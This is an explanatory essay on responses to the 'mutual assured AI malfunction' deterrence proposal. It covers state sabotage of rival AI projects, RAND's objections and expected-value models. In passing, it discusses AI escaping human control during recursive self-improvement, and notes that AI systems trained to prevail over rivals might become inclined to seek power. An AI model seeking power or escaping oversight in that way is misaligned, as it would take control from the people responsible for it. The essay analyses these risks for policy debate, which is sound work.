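# How security analysts, AI safety researchers and officials responded to mutual assured AI malfunction

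## What the proposal says and the deterrence ideas used to judge it

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, a government holds back from seeking lasting dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike.

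Deterrence scholars, AI safety researchers and policy analysts have argued about MAIM ever since. They mostly write for people who already know how the paper's argument leads from superintelligence to sabotage and what Cold War strategists meant by "second strike" or "denial."

### From superintelligence to sabotage

In this debate, superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the summary in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, if one state builds superintelligence first, its rivals are in danger whether or not that state keeps control of the system.

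If the state keeps control of its superintelligence, it has a huge staff of superhuman scientists and engineers that it can put to work on missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the speed at which such a state could keep inventing weapons matters more than any single weapon. The end point would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), his post launching the paper, Hendrycks grants that such dominance probably requires undermining nuclear deterrence, which he calls "a high bar." But the argument only requires rival governments to fear that superintelligence might clear that bar, and to fear it enough to act.

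If the state loses control instead, an AI that nobody can stop threatens everyone, including the state that built it and that state's allies. Promises do little to reassure rivals in either case. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not feel much safer because Washington had promised to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

The danger is sudden because of the intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. People are no longer involved, as they are when researchers use AI as a helper. In the paper's example, a developer builds one AI that can do an AI researcher's job, then runs 10,000 copies of it at 100 times human pace, which gives the labor of a million researchers. Real research wouldn't scale that neatly, since the copies would repeat one another's work and wait for the same chips to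 run their experiments. But the argument holds even if the speedup is far smaller, because a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

Suppose two countries are six months apart in AI development, which is roughly where Wildeford and Delaney put the United States and China when they wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, their critique of the proposal. The leader starts a recursion and moves at ten times the old pace. When the follower reaches the leader's starting point six months later, the leader has made another five years' worth of progress at the old pace. No country would go to war over the original gap, but one might over the new one. A commenter who defended the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that a state's safety depends on the gap in capabilities between it and its rivals, and that a recursion can turn a small gap in time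 into a large gap in capability. For this reason, the proposal treats starting a recursion as a bid for dominance, while ordinary AI development might not be one.

A recursion is also a likely way to lose control, because humans would oversee very little while AI systems redesigned themselves. It therefore carries both dangers, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses it as the main example of a red line, an act that will bring a response.

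The argument also depends on rivals having the means to disrupt an AI project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks adds in his launch post that many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries and many others would fail to get a security clearance, so a national crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project would be hard to keep secret. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on getting ahead.

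Rivals' options therefore range from covert interference with a model's training, to open cyberattacks, to physical damage to a data center. Participants in the debate call any of these "maiming." The commenter would also count stealing a model as maiming, because the theft narrows the gap between the thief and the model's owner.

In the last step of the argument, rivals with both the motive and the means threaten sabotage, and the leading state anticipates this and decides that a bid for dominance isn't worth it. Oscar Delaney, who cowrote the critique with Peter Wildeford, later reduced the reasoning to three claims about the most likely rivals, the United States and China. His *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says the argument requires that China expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence, that China then sabotage American projects, and that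 the United States back down rather than risk a world war. The third claim is the weak point, because even if China had every reason to attack and plenty of ways to do it, the threat could still fail if the United States thought superintelligence was worth the risk.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM "potentially stable" and say that maintaining it could require care. Most of their advice on deterrence is about how to maintain it.

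*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states work out escalation ladders and tell one another about them. An escalation ladder is an ordered series of responses, from mild and covert to severe and open. If Beijing knows that Washington answers a certain kind of project with a certain kind of cyberattack, it is less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a war. States can also use a small disruption to warn a rival that it is approaching a limit and that more severe responses could follow.

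*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centers far from cities. If a rival struck one, fewer people would die, and the attacked government would have less reason to escalate.

The proposal also includes transparency, backed by verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is keeping to limits on AI development. States could confirm where chips are and inspect data centers. One suggestion in the launch post is that AI systems could do part of the inspecting by reading a rival's code and reporting only whether the rival complies. The rival might be more willing to agree because it would reveal almost nothing else. Hendrycks presents this as technical work still to be done. He also expects states to use the threat of maiming as leverage to get inspections.

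Contrary to ordinary security thinking, the proposal's authors don't want AI companies to make themselves secure against attack by a superpower. In his post, Hendrycks recommends guarding against terrorists and disloyal insiders, and considers protection from the most capable states daunting and much less important. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise against hardening (protecting AI facilities, data and supply chains from sabotage) where rivals could see it as a drastic escalation.

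Both *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) give reasons for deliberately leaving AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. The latter, which treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state that fears a rival's project can quietly sabotage a training run instead of going to war, but hardening the project would remove that option without removing the fear.

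A Cold War precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their cities exposed by strictly limiting their missile defenses, because a side that believed it could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, states would similarly leave their AI labs open to sabotage by foreign states, but this would also make the labs easier for those states to steal from, a risk the treaty didn't create.

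The paper's two other parts cover nonproliferation and competitiveness. The nonproliferation part is about keeping advanced chips, models and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The competitiveness part covers military use of AI, domestic chipmaking, and law and political stability at home.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to gain or lose. It requires the ability to carry out a threat and a convincing readiness to do so. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, an international affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, also includes the often overlooked requirement of reassurance, meaning that the adversary must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003. Eight years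 later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited the case as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. For MAIM, reassurance would mean that a state that gives up a recursion can trust its rivals not to sabotage its ordinary data centers anyway or start a recursion of their own.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act itself. In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said America would answer aggression with a great capacity to retaliate, at places of its own choosing. Under that threat, the Soviet Union might overrun territory but lose its cities as a result. Deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail. NATO's divisions in West Germany served this purpose, since an invading army would have had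 to fight through them.

MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. Rivals threaten to make an AI project fail, and a state that loses its project is otherwise roughly where it was. But the state building the AI can also use deterrence, and can undo MAIM if it does so better than its rivals. It can use denial by hardening its data centers, since rivals may conclude that sabotage would fail and not try. It can also use punishment, by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its labs. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy along these lines as one the United States might prefer.

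Mutual assured destruction is the extreme form of deterrence by punishment. It depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Without that ability, a state in a crisis has to worry that an attack will destroy its weapons, and it may decide to use them while it can. The US Navy made the American second strike much more secure in November 1960, when the submarine George Washington left on the first patrol with nuclear-armed Polaris missiles. No attacker could hope to win by striking first, because it could not find all such submarines at once.

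MAIM has a different structure from MAD, which lets both sides own the weapons but forbids using them, because MAIM forbids building the AI system in the first place. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison with MAD was meant for teaching, and that MAD is about retaliation while MAIM is about stopping a project before it succeeds. On their account, the saboteur acts when it sees a threat coming, without waiting for an attack. Critics therefore can't refute MAIM just by showing that it lacks a secure second strike, and defenders can't cite the record of nuclear peace as evidence that it would hold.

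A red line can fail because it is unclear or because the country that drew it doesn't enforce it. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war for a country it had not clearly promised to defend. (Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered.) In August 2012 President Barack Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. A year later Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with nerve gas near Damascus. Obama did not strike, and settled for a deal in which Syria agreed to hand over its stockpile. A vague line can still deter, because an opponent who doesn't know exactly where it runs may keep well away, and much of the dispute over MAIM is about how vague a line on AI research can be and still work.

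International lawyers generally accept truly preemptive attacks as self-defense and generally reject preventive ones. A preemptive attack meets a threat that the attacker believes to be imminent. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in the Sinai. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, as when Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started up and long before Iraq could have had a bomb.

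Sabotage of an AI project could be preemptive or preventive, and the authors have used both words for it. If a rival's recursion is already running and could produce a decisive advantage within months, an attack on it looks fairly close to preemption. If the target is a half-built data center that might one day host a recursion, the attack looks preventive, like Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Early attacks are the most likely to work, so a government that wants to be sure of success has a reason to attack preventively, which is harder to justify.

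### A forecast and a piece of advice

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether the paper was making a descriptive claim (states will behave this way) or a normative one (states should), and they tested only the descriptive claim. The complaint was fair. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the paper's authors write that they expect MAIM to become "the default regime" as nations recognize it. But they also write that for MAIM to work, the United States must make clear that destabilizing projects will provoke retaliation, and must expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It's not obvious why a default regime would need these measures.

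The commenter who defended the paper conceded that it "could have been clearer" and distinguished its two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can monitor and cripple large AI projects, and have good reason to do so when a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The normative claim is that states should keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another even if circumstances change, for example if training comes to need fewer chips in one place or governments bury their data centers. On this view, a state might threaten to sabotage a project just because someone was building it underground. In December 2025, Delaney named these claims "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM." He says the paper defended both and that several replies confused them.

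A reader can accept the forecast and reject the recommendation. An American hawk might agree that China will try to sabotage US labs and conclude that the labs need better security. In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worries about human extinction from AI, David Abecassis says the proposal "correctly frames the strategic dynamic" but doubts that it would produce a stable regime. The same evidence can also weaken the forecast while giving supporters an argument for the recommendation. If spies can't see what happens inside a rival's lab, the forecast is less plausible, but a supporter will take this as a reason for more transparency.

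The claims do depend on each other, however. If rivals were never going to sabotage anything, leaving labs exposed would only help foreign intelligence services. The forecast also depends partly on who believes it, since a threat deters only those who take it seriously. A curator on LessWrong, the forum where Hendrycks posted, complained that Hendrycks and his co-authors kept describing what they wanted as inevitable, which seemed to him like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. That's a reasonable worry about the rhetoric. It's also a reason to give their confidence little weight as evidence, since they want the regime they are predicting.

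Judging the normative claim also requires comparing MAIM with what would happen without it. Delaney sketches three outcomes: sabotage escalates into a nuclear war between the United States and China; the threat of sabotage leads to a negotiated joint slowdown; or China doesn't sabotage at all and the United States races to superintelligence alone. How you rank them depends on how bad you think a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without the extra time, and how you feel about a future shared with China, so people who agree on the military facts can still want opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should, on Delaney's list, put data centers in remote places and leave them open to foreign cyberattack, while someone who prefers the race should harden them now and promise severe retaliation against anyone who attacks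 them.

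## The authors, their supporters and the first public reactions

### Three authors and their interests

*Superintelligence Strategy* had three authors, of whom only Dan Hendrycks worked on AI safety for a living. He ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In a podcast interview for the security and law site Lawfare (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025), he put the chance that AI ends very badly at about 50-50, whereas some years earlier he would have said 80%. He said it was good news that there was now "more of a strategy."

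Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. By 2025 his company White Stork was developing autonomous drones. Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023) that Schmidt had opposed a pause in AI development because it would simply benefit China. His 2025 position is compatible with that, since a state can try to keep up with China without trying to end the competition for good. Days after the paper came out, he became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company.

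Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, when the paper appeared. That week, Scale signed a contract with the US Department of Defense for AI agents to help with military planning and operations. Wang's position has changed the most since then. In April 2025, about a month after the paper, Mark Zuckerberg asked him for advice because Meta's Llama 4 models had been received lukewarmly. According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Wang wrote a long memo after their call on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. In June he became Meta's first chief AI officer, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class.

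Wang, who warned in the 2025 paper that rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence, now runs a superintelligence lab himself. His job doesn't strictly contradict the paper, which accepts ordinary competition in AI and uses an intelligence recursion as its main red line, but a foreign government that took the paper seriously would have good reason to watch his data centers. Wang still worries about recursion. In a November 2026 essay, which The New Indian Express quoted in *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement." The essay urged AI companies to give safety and security more weight, whereas the 2025 paper relied on governments to threaten one another.

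Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* characterized the paper as a sales pitch for the idea that if AI is all-powerful and dangerous, governments should buy it from the responsible people who warned them. That criticism fits the paper's chapter on competitiveness, which recommends more military use of AI, better than it fits MAIM. The authors argued against a government crash program, even though one would presumably have brought Scale AI a lot of business.

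### The launch and the press

The Center for AI Safety released a standard version and a longer expert version, which it recommended to policy professionals. The website's address contains the words "national security" but not "safety". Hendrycks told Frazier that AI might become a much bigger political issue within months, and that he wanted there to be "at least something lying around" when people asked what to do. Milton Friedman used almost the same words about having free-market ideas ready for a crisis. China had also nearly caught up with the United States in AI, which weakened the case for the main rival strategy, a Manhattan Project in which Washington would build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do.

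In the same interview, Hendrycks conceded that Chinese officials weren't talking about mutual sabotage and probably weren't thinking about it. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later." That is a more modest claim than the paper's, which calls MAIM "the default regime" in one heading.

The authors wrote their TIME article for Americans worried about China. They began with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released that January, and in their first example China has the lead and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. They added that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably respond to an American lead in the same way. They left out the advice that American labs should not try to make themselves secure against a superpower, which an American official would probably find hardest to accept.

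Most journalists took the paper as a warning against a Manhattan Project for AI. A congressional commission had proposed one in November 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had just said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project." Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, summarized the authors' alternative as deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) had a similar emphasis but included early objections from RAND. Both articles presented sabotage mainly as something China might do if the United States races. Gizmodo said more directly that the authors also wanted the United States to develop its own cyberattacks.

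The nuclear comparison also got a lot of attention, and the Daily Caller News Foundation used it in a headline, *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. Hendrycks and colleagues had invited the comparison by describing MAIM in their abstract as a regime "resembling" nuclear deterrence. Two weeks later, Hendrycks played it down in his interview with Frazier.

At least one post on the forum LessWrong, *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, took the paper as a plan for war. It quoted the paper's list of possible measures, which includes blackmail, attacks on nearby power plants and threats to non-AI assets, and said the list sounded like a "hot war." It also objected that the authors had dismissed a moratorium on AI development as "aspirational, but not a viable plan." The authors' interests do matter here, since a moratorium would have hurt Scale AI's business.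 That doesn't make them wrong about whether states could agree on a moratorium, but it's a reason to want a fuller argument.

### Endorsements

The warmest praise came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, said that no earlier plan for AI and national security had been as bold, smart or practical. Because of the fund's ties to Hendrycks, the statement isn't evidence of how outsiders judged the paper. Hendrycks told Frazier that national security people interested in AI had received the paper well, but he didn't name any of them.

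Unreserved endorsements from former officials, deterrence scholars or executives with no tie to the authors are hard to find. This doesn't count heavily against the paper, because people seldom publicly praise a policy paper they had nothing to do with. But the authors' prominence doesn't mean that experts in general agree with them.

In the Washington Examiner article *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called MAIM "a valuable conceptual scaffold" and a possible cornerstone for international agreements. But he said he had never fully believed in the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he found antiquated and speculative, and that the United States should lead the race with China close behind. He saw a use for clear thresholds and transparency about data centers, but gave no evidence of his own that states would carry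 out the sabotage meant to enforce them.

### Mowshowitz: worth having in reserve

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the whole paper in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He agrees with the authors that the approach of superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't building it, whether or not it also threatens humanity (he thinks it does), and that governments therefore need a plan. He supports export controls and domestic chipmaking, and calls MAIM "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold.

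He is most concerned by the assumptions about what governments believe. A government can be deterred only if it believes that superintelligence is a serious prospect, that at least one major rival believes this too, that a rival will escalate to stop it, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. If it doubts any of these, it may go ahead.

Mowshowitz doubts that rivals would act, because North Korea bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and it was right. He also argues that superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb, so a government that saw a rival approaching it would be tempted to pretend that nothing was happening. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, crediting the writer Robert Wright, argued that on current forecasts a rational adversary should already have been sabotaging American projects by 2025,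 but there was no sign of it. The reader wondered whether rivals were counting on espionage to keep up.

Mowshowitz also doubts that limited sabotage would accomplish much, because developers keep backups, human saboteurs will find it harder to do damage as AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking, and cyberattacks will get harder once companies take defense seriously. He asks what a delay of a few months would achieve. The proposal's defenders can reasonably answer that a six-month delay would eliminate one country's six-month lead over another. But the saboteur would then have to attack again, against developers who had learned from the first attack.

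One of his criticisms partly supports the proposal. The authors expect an American bid for monopoly to bring escalation, but he thinks they are too pessimistic because a successful strike wouldn't necessarily widen the conflict. If he is right, rivals can threaten strikes at less risk to themselves, which makes their threats more credible. However, he also thinks that firing missiles at many data centers would probably start a full-scale war, and he expects the attacks he considers fairly safe to achieve the least.

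He concludes that governments should prepare by having the ability to set up such a regime "in your back pocket," but he finds it strange to call MAIM the default. He thinks the regime would be very difficult even if everyone agreed to it, because the rewards for cheating in secret would be immense.

### *Against racing to AGI*: better than a race, perhaps

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss MAIM while arguing against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task. In *Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, they ask whether racing is in a state's own interest.

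People who favor racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The two philosophers assign lower payoffs to both states racing, because that makes catastrophe more likely, and to one state racing alone, because it may not get far enough ahead to dominate. They assign a higher payoff to mutual restraint, because deterrence and cooperation would both limit the risks.

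| Outcome for a state | Payoff if racing's supporters are right | Payoff after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. After the changes, a state does best to hold back if its rival does (5 against 3), but it should still race if its rival races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the difficulty is that each state must trust the other to hold back. Deterrence could help because a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing alone, so its rival can more easily trust it to hold back.

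Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support deterrence only tentatively. In their abstract, they list "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives with much smaller risks than a race. In discussing MAIM itself, however, they say they can't determine whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

Their main worry is that AI projects will become so well protected against cyberattacks and sabotage that rivals can threaten them only with missiles. They expect developers to fix security flaws with AI systems and catch saboteurs with better surveillance. They add that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. In their example, a state starts hiding its AI work, and a rival wrongly concludes that a certain data center is training the most advanced model yet. The rival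 must then consider firing on the data center to keep its threat credible.

In a Lawfare interview, Hendrycks called missile strikes "pretty needless" because an attacker could instead disable the power plant that supplies a data center. This would get around the lab's own defenses, but a developer that expected such attacks could protect its power supply too. If the plant also served a city, attacking it would be much more provocative.

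*Against racing to AGI* also treats deterrence as temporary. Algorithms and chips will keep improving while the biggest projects are on hold, so a state could eventually pass today's frontier without a giant data center for its rivals to attack. Deterrence also works only if everyone who matters knows about it. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. The paper alludes to President Kennedy's remark that there was always somebody who didn't get the word. For AI, that might be a lab that starts a big training run without knowing that a foreign government considers it a red line.

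During a long standoff, states might train AI systems to prevail over a hostile power, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power themselves, though states might do this even without a standoff. A long standoff would also give researchers more time to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are confident that states should pursue cooperation but uncertain whether they should pursue deterrence. They hope that deterrence could buy time for an agreement, but warn that it could also create enough hostility to prevent one.

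## RAND's March 2025 critique: threats that may not deter

Specialists in military strategy began objecting to MAIM within about a week of the paper's release. On March 13, 2025, RAND, a research organization whose analysts worked out much of American nuclear strategy in the 1950s, published the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Mazarr summarized the commentary's objections and quoted its main warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). Hendrycks and Khoja quote and answer another passage, about what a state loses by giving up its project.

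Mazarr calls MAIM compelling and credits it with starting a necessary debate. He accepts the fear behind it and notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. But he doubts that threatening sabotage would help. Most of the commentary's objections are about whether the threat would work, though it also objects to the threat's legitimacy, calling it "unilateral and coercive."

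### Whether a rival could carry out the threat

Mazarr argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. China in particular has few non-nuclear weapons that can reach Virginia or Texas, where many American data centers are.

Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary" and don't propose hundreds of strikes, so the objection matters only if covert sabotage and cyberattacks fail. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

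The number of targets also depends on what the rival is doing. Training one very large model takes many closely linked chips, which favors a few huge sites. In a recursion, where AI does the research that improves AI, a developer can spread copies of its AI researcher across ordinary data centers, although the experiments they design may still need a big cluster. An attacker who also wanted to stop the copies would face a number of targets closer to RAND's hundreds.

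Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think war would be much more likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but it had aerial photographs of the missile sites, whereas a recursion would look much like any other work in a data center.

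### Choosing the moment to strike

Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist, even though UN inspectors had been in the country for months. AI would be harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and that researchers' tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

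Even with good intelligence, a government would have to decide what to look for, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large, fully autonomous recursion would clearly warrant disruption. That threshold is reasonable, but labs will probably approach it gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering. A government would have to decide how little human supervision makes a project fully autonomous, and then find out how much supervision remains in a foreign lab.

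Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly where the line is, and no one has tested it by taking down the US power grid. But a state loses very little by staying well away from that line. An AI developer that stayed equally far from a vague line on automated research would give up some of its most valuable work, so it has much more reason to test how close it can get.

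Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can then prevent the attack. Mazarr describes this as having a veto over the other side's MAIM strategy. It gives the leading state a reason to hurry and hide its work, and the rival a reason to attack early, when the evidence is worst.

Superintelligence might not provide much of a veto. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* raises a related doubt. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, reaching level 30 might bring dominance over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29, and the rival might stay close by stealing models. A state with a small lead would then have no veto. These doubts do little to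 support MAIM, however, because a rival that nobody can disarm has less reason to sabotage other states' AI projects.

The objections about the threshold and the veto are also hard to reconcile. In his 2026 essay, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. That would explain why there is no obvious time to strike, but it would also mean that the leader never suddenly becomes immune to attack. The veto is a serious problem only if progress is fast, and a recursion might then be easier to notice.

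Rehman and colleagues expected the uncertainty to put both governments on edge. In the passage Mazarr quotes, each side watches the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia," and "the result could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." The phrase recalls *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 article by RAND's Albert Wohlstetter. He argued that bombers exposed to surprise attack made nuclear deterrence much less secure than people assumed, and MAIM would deliberately leave AI projects exposed too.

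Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead states to attack early or by mistake, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and would be worse without MAIM's escalation ladders and inspections. They are right to compare MAIM with a race, since governments would be frightened in either case. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may seem to be backing down if it waits when the evidence is doubtful, a problem it would not have if it had made no threat. Inspections would improve the evidence, but until states agreed to them, MAIM could make a government's mistakes harder to avoid.

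### Why losing the project may not be enough

The commentary's strongest objection applies even if the rival can see the project, knows when to act and can probably stop it. Rehman and colleagues argue that the leading state might still go ahead, because halting has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack." The state loses the program either way, so it may as well try.

In a made-up example, a state that holds back scores zero. A state that races gains 100 points if it succeeds and loses 5 points whether or not it succeeds, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. Racing therefore leaves the state 5 points ahead on average (10% of 100, minus 5), so it races even though it will probably fail.

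Now suppose that when rivals stop the project, they also do 20 worth of damage to other things the state cares about. This happens 90% of the time, so it lowers the expected result of racing by 18, to −13, and the state holds back. The added punishment deters the state where denial alone did not, even though the rivals are no better at stopping the project than before.

More generally, let G be the gain from success, K the cost of the attempt, s the chance that rivals stop it, and E the extra damage they do when they stop it. A state that cares only about the average result races when (1 − s)G is greater than K + sE. The table varies the illustration's numbers to show which matter most.

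| Illustrative case | Expected result of racing | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 100, cost 5, 90% chance of being stopped, no extra damage | 5 | Races |
| The same, but a 96% chance of being stopped | −1 | Holds back |
| The same as the first case, but the attempt costs 12 | −2 | Holds back |
| The same as the first case, with extra damage of 20 | −13 | Holds back |
| Extra damage of 20, but only a 70% chance of being stopped | 11 | Races |

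Denial can therefore deter by itself if it is reliable enough. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter, and with a prize of 1,000 and the same cost, more than 99.5%. This is a problem for MAIM, which assumes that superintelligence could bring lasting dominance. The more a government believes that, the more it will value the prize and the less a probable failure will discourage it.

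*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI, has a similar result for nuclear war. In the model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of acting, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation. Greater damage from retaliation therefore raises the value a strike must have. In the model's AGI race, D is the cost of a global catastrophe, and it doesn't affect the decision to go ahead because waiting doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely and there is no second strike.

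The formula for a first strike has the same form as the condition in the illustration. If I is 5 and π is 10%, the prize has to exceed 50 without retaliation and 230 with retaliation of 20. A racing state faces the lower threshold if sabotage only stops its project, and the threshold rises toward the higher one if sabotage also hurts the state elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, a case that fits RAND's objection rather well. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and by 2013 had installed about 19,000. It accepted limits in an interim agreement that November, after sanctions had cut its oil exports by more than half. Analysts disagree about how much the sanctions mattered, but unlike the worm, they hurt Iran well outside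 its nuclear program.

### Where extra damage could come from

RAND's claim that a state loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged is too strong for some kinds of sabotage. MAIM's main red line is on recursion, so a state that respects it keeps its ordinary AI industry. A state that crosses it and has a data center destroyed loses not only the recursion but also the data center's income and military uses. This additional loss is part of E in the illustration, but it comes mainly from physical attacks. If a rival secretly corrupts a training run, the developer loses some weeks of work but keeps its chips, so RAND's objection applies almost fully to the mild, covert attacks preferred under MAIM.

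The extra damage could also be deliberate. The most severe step on the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes threats to assets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, called "Threat of Sabotage," in which states can also retaliate in other ways against a rival that breaks the rules, although the paper expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable the regime would be. Trade sanctions might be enough, because with the numbers above, any extra damage greater than about 5.6 makes racing a losing bet.

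The danger of war could also serve as the punishment, as in Wildeford and Delaney's version of the argument, where the United States backs down to avoid a war with China. Even a small risk can be enough. If each act of sabotage carries a 2% chance of a war that would bring a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 20, the same as in the illustration. The economist Thomas Schelling, who also worked at RAND, described this kind of threat as one that "leaves something to chance." It can work even if neither side would deliberately choose war.

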